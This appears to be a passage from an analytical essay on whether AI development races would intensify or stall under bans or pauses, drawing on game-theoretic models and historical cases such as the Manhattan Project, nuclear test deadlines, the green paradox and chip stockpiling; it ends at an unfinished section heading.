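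Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. People's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

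The finding in the title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers did not randomly assign players to be ahead or behind, so they cannot say that position caused the behaviour.

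The rules also meant that a player who was behind had little to lose by gambling, because losers could not suffer a setback. A real company can have an accident that ruins it or other people, even if it never takes the lead.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*) gave versions of this game to AI models and found no common response to falling behind. In races of three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. These results are weak evidence of how human executives would act, especially since a small model the researchers tested could recite the rules but often lost track of the race.

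Suppose a one-sided restraint puts the leading company behind its rival. If falling behind does make people reckless, that company will want to cut corners, while its rival will have less need to. If the restraint also prevents the company from cutting corners, the only effect left would be the rival's reduced need to do so, at least until the restraint ended. There is better evidence that people copy Unsafe moves, and this is a bigger problem for voluntary pledges, because a company can drop a pledge as soon as its rival speeds up.

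In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A company that has just lost the lead is not weak, so whether it held back would depend on how badly it wanted to keep the new leader from winning.

### The Manhattan Project's absent rival

In these models a rival always exists, but the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, spent most of the Second World War racing a German bomb project that barely existed. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never organised a large industrial programme. American leaders did not know this. The museum also reports that, unless they had positive evidence to the contrary,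 they assumed Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes a belief that Germany was significantly ahead.

American secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. Military intelligence officers could not be told anything about atomic energy, so they did not know what to look for in Germany.

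Fear of Germany affected how much risk people would accept. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that he privately urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to proceed partly to uncertainty about German progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

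This case does not fit the result that teams are safer when they know less. The Americans had a huge lead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it has such a lead can be completely safe and still win. But the Americans were uncertain about their lead and imagined a close race. Under a ban without inspections, governments could make the same mistake, each assuming that a rival's programme was advancing when it had stopped or had never begun.

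In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, an Allied team that searched for German atomic research behind the advancing armies, captured documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his recollection that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

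The project continued. The United States was still at war with Japan, and it dropped two atomic bombs there in August 1945. It was also beginning to see the Soviet Union as a rival. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and took a considerable part of the world's radium.

Similarly, in the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, with hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

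## When developers stop if their rivals stop

In the models so far, somebody always builds the AI, and competitors choose only how careful to be. Some heads of AI companies say they would rather not race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models a race in which competitors can stop and a disaster would ruin all of them.

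### How far two firms would go

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. While the leading firm keeps developing, there is a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

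Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. Let m be the rate at which going further raises its profit, and λ the hazard. Over a short time dt, continuing raises all its future profit by a fraction m dt and destroys all of it with probability λ dt. The firm therefore stops when

m ≤ λ.

If another year of progress would raise profit by 30 percent and the hazard is 20 percent a year, the firm carries on, and it stops when the hazard reaches 30 percent.

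Suppose both firms are level and still moving when λ reaches m. If either stops, the other is in the position just described and stops too. Each firm can work this out, so neither has to fear that its rival will carry on alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology doesn't go past this point in any equilibrium, provided that each firm sees at once when the other stops. The technology also goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started.

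Stopping at the upper limit can still be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, better technology by itself raises profit by 30 percent a year, while the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. If market shares never change, the firms stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance that disaster has struck by then. If the firm with the better technology also takes customers from the other, m can be as high as 80 percent. According to the formulas, the race then ends after 1.9 to 3.5 years, with a 44 to 78 percent chance of disaster. Both firms would do better to stop together after one year, because neither takes customers from the other while their technology is level.

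### Slow news and distrust

The upper limit depends on each firm seeing the other stop. Detection lag is the time it takes a firm to learn what a competitor has done. During the lag, a firm that has stopped loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and the hazard continues. If the lag is long enough, no firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes a possible equilibrium.

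In a simple case, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and the firm discounts future profit at rate r. The hazard λ is constant and higher than α. Racing for ever can then sustain itself only if the average detection lag is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

With the values Fudenberg and Koh use for illustration (α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and λ = 1, all per year), the limit is 15 years. That is surprisingly long for a technology expected to cause a disaster within about a year. It is so long because the race is nearly worthless to both firms and each is certain that the other will stop as soon as it hears the news. In the formula, the limit also rises with λ, so a more dangerous technology is easier to stop.

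With a shorter lag the firms do stop, but each would like the other to stop first, because it can then profit from its lead until the news arrives. This delays them somewhat. Under fairly general conditions, their average overshoot past the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might be one that would never stop, whatever it learned. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", though a company that dismissed the danger would behave the same way. A firm that does not trust its rival can still stop in two ways. It can stop first and hope the rival follows, or it can stop on a date when both expect to stop, without waiting for proof.

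Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by cheating on the common stopping date and racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Neither firm will stop if both wait for that proof.

Suppose the other values are the same as before, but each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 years, the firms may either stop together or race to disaster. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster, because waiting for proof has become too tempting and going first is still too risky. Going first is worthwhile only if the lag is shorter than about seven months. Even with instant detection, the chance that two firms willing to stop still race for ever could be as high as 30 percent.

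Weak inspections could therefore be worse than none for governments that deeply distrust each other. But the model fixes the level of trust at the start, so it leaves out an important benefit of real inspections, which might build trust by repeatedly finding no violations.

The results also depend on firms stopping permanently, which matters for pauses because they are meant to end. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their upper limit no longer holds if firms can start again. The threat to resume could keep a race going beyond that limit or persuade firms to stop well before it.

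Stopping must also remove the danger. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a firm bears that risk whatever it does, and only the growth of the risk can deter it. The stopping condition becomes

m ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows. Say the hazard is growing by six percentage points a year and r is 10 percent. At a hazard of 10 percent, a firm stops once further progress adds less than 30 percent a year to its profit. At a hazard of 50 percent, it carries on until the gain falls below 10 percent. Firms that already live with a severe danger have less to lose, so they accept more of it.

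### Keeping pace with safety research

Two months later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) used a model in which firms can slow down, pause and start again. Amodei had just called for "pacing the frontier", or developing AI slowly enough for safety research and institutions to catch up.

In this model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. There is no hazard until the leading firm gets ahead of safety, and the hazard then lasts until safety catches up. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety can therefore race at speed 1 or stay level with safety at speed g.

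The developers' choice depends on how the hazard of racing compares with the profit from the extra speed, 1 − g. If both race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one holds back, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival advances anyway. These two amounts divide the possible cases into three regions.

| Hazard of racing | What can happen |
|---|---|
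| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two amounts | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both |

(If the hazard grows during the race, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

In the middle region, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, which lies between the region's limits of 0.5 and 1. Two firms that start level and pace for ever each earn a total of 0.40, measured in years of current profit, against 0.345 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader earns only 0.340. This is slightly less than it would earn by racing, so it races too.

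Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With the same α and β and a constant hazard of 0.45, the firms can only race when g is 0.5. When g is 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms pace themselves. Pacing is also easier to sustain when the hazard is higher or the firms are more patient.

The threat of a race can keep two firms at the safe speed if each will race for ever once the other speeds up. But companies often have more capable models in-house than they have released. If a model stays hidden for a time L before release, a firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts.

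Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the illustration, with a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of about seven months. With a hazard of 0.6, it allows about one month. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above 1 it can survive any lag. They conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Faster disclosure has no harmful side effect here, unlike in their earlier model, because neither firm suspects that the other would never stop.

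### What competition adds to the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the difference between racing and pacing. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Meanwhile, safety research accumulates and makes later systems less dangerous, so a delay can save lives.

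A company that speeds up adds to a shared danger, but it ignores what its rivals would lose in a disaster. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The company also improves its chance of becoming the market leader, at its rivals' expense. In this contest, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

To see how strong these motives are, consider how much safety a company demands in return for one more month of delay. Let N be the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to a head start, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. A racing company accepts the month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the hazards over the whole period, by at least

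Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is then 0.75 percent and the second 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, none could get ahead, and they would take the whole danger into account. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction in the danger of only 0.25 percent.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
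|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a halt. Progress continues mainly because the companies' computing power doubles every six months. Gan chose this pace to maximise the companies' joint payoff, without counting any harm to the public, so in his model the companies would want to slow almost to a stop if they could act together.

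These figures are illustrative, and several are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the contest until racing companies matched them. The model is therefore not evidence that a real race would take 18 months or be that dangerous. If the assumed risk under racing is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

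The model does not work if the risk from racing is below about 12 percent, because no contest would then lead companies to choose the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates are not specific to a race at full speed. In the model, delay helps only because it allows more safety research. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, companies would just be exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

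### When one company slows down alone

Gan fixes one company's research share and calculates how the other two respond. When the first company holds back, the others slow down too, though by less. The argument against bans implies that they would speed up.

| The restrained company's research share | Its rivals' share (50% before) | Chance of catastrophe | The same limit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
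| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that almost stops unilaterally lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. In the contest over a fixed prize, the remaining claimants tried harder instead, but they faced no risk of disaster.

When one company drops back, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win the prize. Each rival therefore has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But a head start also raises a rival's chances of winning by more when those chances are closer to one half, which is a reason to speed up.

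When the restraint is small, Gan shows that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a company keeps without winning it, where N is the number of companies, and speed up if it is worth less. With two companies, this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. For the rivals to slow down with three companies, the prize must be worth more than three times what a losing company keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's example has three companies and a prize worth exactly three times what a losing company keeps, so a slight restraint has no effect on the rivals. They slow down in the table because the restraint there is large.

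The argument against bans is therefore strongest here when there are many companies and losing the race does them little harm. This is unexpected, since people usually worry most about winner-take-all races. Those races are faster to begin with, but a company that expects to win one also has the most to lose.

The table assumes that the restrained company keeps its pledge to go slowly. It would gain by speeding up again, because at the slow pace another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25 percent, and a racing company would accept the delay only for a cut of about 8.3 percent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold. His companies also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot promise to stay slow only as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can make that promise, which is why pacing sometimes lasts in their model without a regulator.

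### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia have already made a joint promise. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention the speed of development.

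Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. It could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The companies would offset part of the improvement by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would bring the chance down to 4.1 percent.

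The model does not measure how well the audits work. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that audits could also let each company know that its rivals are not secretly pulling ahead. Companies would need to see each other's audit results for this, and Gan notes that the accord does not require anyone to publish them. If the accord's four promises became law, companies would have to keep them, but each could still choose its own speed.

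Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish all its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In the model, the companies then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. He warns that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

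### Would states choose to stop?

People who argue that a ban is hopeless usually have the United States and China in mind, and two recent models of such a rivalry seem to reach different conclusions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect states to keep accelerating until they have a way to coordinate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

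In RAND's model, two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to win the race to build AGI, and the winner gets A while the loser gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected reward, so it benefits only if that gain is more than c.

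Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone brings an extra 16 before c is subtracted. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get at the normal pace. If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 56 instead of 60, so neither gains by accelerating if the other keeps to the normal pace. But if a country expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it then gets 40 instead of 24. This is true however high c is, because both countries bear c once the rival has accelerated, and caution only makes a country more likely to lose.

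In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can pause, which reduces the risk from its own work to zero, while racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is at a disadvantage but can still win, so a state with a large lead may be able to accept the disadvantage. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations.

- If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause, whatever the other does.
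- If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.
- A leader may also pause while a laggard races, because the laggard sees its only chance to overtake.

The third situation is much like RAND's example with c at 20, so the two models agree over a wide range. But when a state expects its rival to race, it always accelerates in RAND's model and may still pause in the other. Three assumptions account for most of this difference.

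| | Roussel and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can a state pause? | Yes | No, it can only refrain from accelerating |
| Will anyone build the technology? | Uncertain | Certain |
| If the rival races, can restraint still reduce the danger? | Yes | No |

The last assumption matters most. It implies that only the first of Grace's wooden horses adds to the danger. RAND's report acknowledges that its results would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. Two probably would be more dangerous if the risk is losing control of AI, because each reckless project is another chance for that to happen. But if one reckless project were already almost certain to end in disaster, a second would add little danger, and RAND's assumption would be close to the truth.

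Roussel and colleagues find that states race more when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, and that doubt widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense. In a version of Abraham and colleagues' model where countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. With c at 10, countries can keep to a normal pace if it brings each of them enough of an advantage per round over accelerating. The necessary advantage is less than 1 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and 6 if the chance is 50 percent.

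Present conditions are unfavourable on both accounts. American and Chinese AI systems are nearly level, and Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is strongest when rivals are level. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but expect it to grow because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from scientists and surveys such as a 2023 YouGov poll, in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. However, governments make the decisions in both models, and these letters and polls do not measure what the American and Chinese governments believe.

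## Rushing to finish before a ban takes effect

In the models so far, restrictions take effect as soon as they are adopted. Real laws and treaties usually come with months or years of notice, so developers can rush to finish before the restrictions start.

### How a deadline moves work forward

A developer decides when to finish a project by comparing the gains from finishing now with those from finishing later. A future ban lowers the value of finishing later, so the developer hurries if it can work faster and can keep using what it finishes before the ban takes effect.

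Suppose a company has trained an AI model and plans to test it until month 18 before releasing it. The model would bring in $100 million, and the company expects accidents to cost it $5 million, which leaves $95 million. If it released the model in month 12, sales would be the same, but the company would have found fewer faults and would expect accidents to cost it $30 million. That would leave $70 million, so the company prefers to wait.

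Now suppose a law forbids the release of such models after month 12 but exempts those already on the market. The company would bring in nothing by waiting until month 18 but can still bring in $70 million by releasing in month 12, so it releases the model six months early, with six months less testing.

Without the exemption, the company would have to withdraw the model in month 12. It could release the model in month 9 and sell it for three months at $4 million a month, but that would bring in only $12 million, and the model would have had even less testing. If the company expects accidents in those months to cost more than $12 million, it cancels the release.

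The company can have reason to rush even when the ban is uncertain. If it sees a 30 percent chance that the law will pass with the exemption, waiting has an expected value of 70 percent of $95 million, or $66.5 million, which is less than the $70 million from an early release. With these numbers, the company hurries once the chance of a ban exceeds 26 percent. A rush can therefore begin while a bill is still in committee, and it does harm even if the bill fails.

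A company rushing to meet the deadline is likely to cut safety testing, because a manager can end testing at any time, while training cannot be shortened much without more chips. If the model in the example needed training until month 15, the company could meet the deadline only by training a smaller model.

### The green paradox

Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, found a similar problem in climate policy. Governments often plan to tax carbon lightly at first and more heavily later, so that the economy has time to adjust. He argued that such a plan can speed up global warming because the owners of oil and coal will sell more before the tax rises, an effect he called the green paradox.

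An owner can sell a barrel of oil today and invest the profit, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it next year. If the interest rate is 5 percent and the profit on a barrel will rise from $100 to $105, the two choices are equally good. A 20 percent tax on the profit in both years leaves $80 today or $84 next year, still a 5 percent difference, so the owner has no reason to change the timing. If the tax will rise to 30 percent next year, waiting brings only $73.50, so the owner sells today.

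A tax on the price of oil can rise slightly without bringing extraction forward, because it also makes costly extraction less attractive. According to Sinn, the timing stays the same if the tax rate grows each year by the owner's discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. Extraction costs were about 15 percent of the price of crude oil in 2006. At that share and a discount rate of 5 percent, a 20 percent tax could rise only to 20.15 percent after a year without speeding up extraction.

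Sinn also shows that oil owners extract faster when they fear losing their property. A developer that expects a ban at some unknown date is in much the same position. But Sinn assumes that owners have a fixed stock and will eventually sell all of it, so selling a barrel early leaves one fewer to sell later. AI developers, unlike oil owners and gold miners, don't use up a stock.

The paradox also doesn't apply to every climate policy. Sinn lists binding limits on quantity among the policies that would work, and such limits are closer to a ban than a tax is.

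### What happened to coal before 1995

Most research on the green paradox has been theoretical. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) looked for evidence of it in the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-burning power stations. The program became law in November 1990 and applied to 263 older, dirtier generating units from January 1995 and to most others from 2000. Mine owners therefore had about four years to sell coal, especially high-sulphur coal, before the limit reduced demand. If Sinn was right, coal should have become cheaper during those years, and power stations should have burned more of it and chosen dirtier kinds.

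Coal did become cheaper on the spot market, where buyers purchase without a long-term contract. It cost 9 percent less in 1990–92 than in the previous three years, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40 percent. Di Maria and colleagues had no group of unaffected mines for comparison, so it is less certain that the announcement caused the general fall in price. They also counted 1990 as a year after the announcement, although Bush signed the law in November. He had proposed it in the summer of 1989, so mine owners may have reacted before he signed it.

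They could compare how much coal was bought by power stations that faced the 1995 limit and by others in the same states. The affected stations as a group did not buy more coal, but those that relied heavily on the spot market did, by roughly 14 to 17 percent relative to other affected stations. From 1991, the affected stations also began to buy cleaner coal on the spot market, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The shift was larger in states where regulators demanded to see and approve each company's plan for meeting the limit.

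Di Maria and colleagues explain that most of these power stations could do little to burn more coal before the rules took effect. Many were old and already ran at close to full capacity, and long-term contracts tied them to their suppliers. Expanding a power station for four years of cheap coal would have made no economic sense. They still think a green paradox could arise in climate policy, because fuel users in countries without strict rules would be freer to take advantage of low prices.

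AI developers resemble the stations that bought on the spot market, because they can move chips between projects and cut a test short at any time. But the effect of the approved plans suggests that regulators can influence how companies spend the time before a deadline. If developers had to file a safety plan a year in advance, some might start the safety work early too.

### Forests without woodpeckers

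Landowners in North Carolina had more opportunity to act early. The Endangered Species Act forbids killing a protected animal or damaging its habitat, but it restricts landowners only once the animal lives on their land. A landowner whose forest is suitable but has no protected animals can legally cut it down, which keeps the animals from settling there.

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests mainly in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find them. Under 1985 guidelines, a landowner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony.

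Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990. They estimated how the number of nearby woodpecker colonies affected an owner's decision to cut, after allowing for the age, species and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut between the surveys. With 171 colonies nearby, the average for the area with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9 percent.

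Owners in that area also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few colonies. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly early. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. One landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his cycle from 80 years to 40 after woodpeckers settled on part of his land.

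Owners cut an estimated 5,000 to 15,000 acres early, at most 1.6 percent of the region's 961,000 acres of suitable private forest. The share was about 5 percent where woodpeckers were most common. Lueck and Michael could not say whether the law did more harm than good, because it also stopped owners from cutting forest where woodpeckers already lived, and nobody knows how much of that forest they would have cut otherwise.

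The result has some weak points. The number of colonies within five miles had no statistically significant effect, though one would expect the closest birds to matter most. Lueck and Michael suggest that the law already protected some of those plots, so their owners could not cut them. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found early cutting only among industrial landowners. But Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* independently found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

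The effect seems to have faded. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), a draft follow-up, found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the old-growth forest that owners had to keep for each colony. From 1995 it also promised owners who protected their existing woodpeckers that it would not restrict them further if more arrived. Both changes gave owners less reason to cut early.

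A definite date can cause a much bigger rush than a vague risk. In early 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Digging a ditch is quick and cheap, and a drained wetland stays drained. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that landowners in the town of Boiling Spring Lakes applied to clear their lots in 2006 as soon as they heard that officials were mapping woodpecker habitat.

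### The last nuclear tests before a treaty

Governments also hurry before a deadline, as they did before the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, but its limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, was not due to apply until 31 March 1976. In the meantime, the United States set off several larger explosions in Nevada, the last in mid-March 1976.

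The delay let both countries test large warheads while they still could, and the treaty did not require them to give up any warhead they had already tested. But Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the need for very large tests had greatly declined because new missiles carried several warheads aimed at different targets. This gave both countries less reason to hurry, and some of the American tests would probably have taken place even without a treaty.

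The deadline also held, although the treaty did not come into force until 1990. The White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976) explains that President Ford's administration would not send the treaty to the Senate until the two governments reached a second agreement on explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the limit from the planned date.

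France and China faced a similar deadline in 1995, when governments were negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests and planned to finish it in 1996. President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would end its three-year moratorium, carry out up to eight tests and then sign the treaty. France carried out six by January 1996, partly to gather data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. China held its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. Both signed the treaty in September.

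The deadline clearly affected France, which had stopped testing and then resumed. China's behaviour is harder to interpret. It held two tests a year from 1994 to 1996, so the approaching ban did not noticeably raise its pace. Neither country has declared a nuclear test since, and the French tests made the ban easier for France to accept.

India's case is the most disputed. In late 1995, while the treaty was being negotiated, India prepared a nuclear test but called it off after American satellites spotted the preparations and the US government objected. India refused to sign the treaty in 1996 and tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it, and it provided for a conference after three years if any had not. India could therefore expect the pressure to grow from 1999 onward. Jaswant Singh, an adviser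 to the Indian prime minister, later defended the 1998 tests by arguing that the test ban and the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had narrowed India's options.

But the treaty did not bind a country that had not signed it, and other events explain the date at least as well. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had promised in its election programme to make India a nuclear power, took office in March 1998. Pakistan tested a new medium-range missile in April. The preparations of 1995 suggest the negotiations made some Indian leaders want to test sooner, but the change of government probably determined when India tested.

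### Stockpiled chips and exempted models

Chips are easy to buy early because a company can store them. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia then designed weaker ones that it could still sell there. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion worth of these chips for delivery that year and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia processors for 2024. The companies feared new controls, but they also needed chips for the boom in chatbots, so they would have placed some of these orders anyway.

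The US government announced the new controls in October 2023. It at first allowed 30 days before they took effect, but within a week it told Nvidia to apply them at once. Nvidia then needed a licence to deliver the chips its Chinese customers had ordered for the following year.

The same happened with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them running. Reuters reported in August 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling it from Samsung ahead of expected American limits. One source said that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The United States announced the limits that December. The early purchases temporarily gave Chinese developers more computing power than the controls were meant to allow, but they are not enough to judge how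 the controls worked in the long run.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to meet rules on transparency and copyright. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Releasing a model just before the deadline rather than just after it therefore gave a company two more years to comply.

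There is no sign that developers rushed to release models before that date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, on 7 August. Both could have gained the two-year exemption by launching a week earlier. This shows that the exemption mattered little to two of the leading companies, though others may have hurried.

The companies had little to lose by missing the date. The Act still let them sell their models, and enforcement of penalties would start only in August 2026, as datenschutz notizen's *EU AI Act obligations for general purpose AI models take effect* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed a voluntary code of practice for meeting the new rules. A two-year exemption matters less in an industry that replaces its best models every few months. A ban on new models with a permanent exemption for old ones would give developers a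 much stronger reason to hurry.

### Exemptions that reward haste

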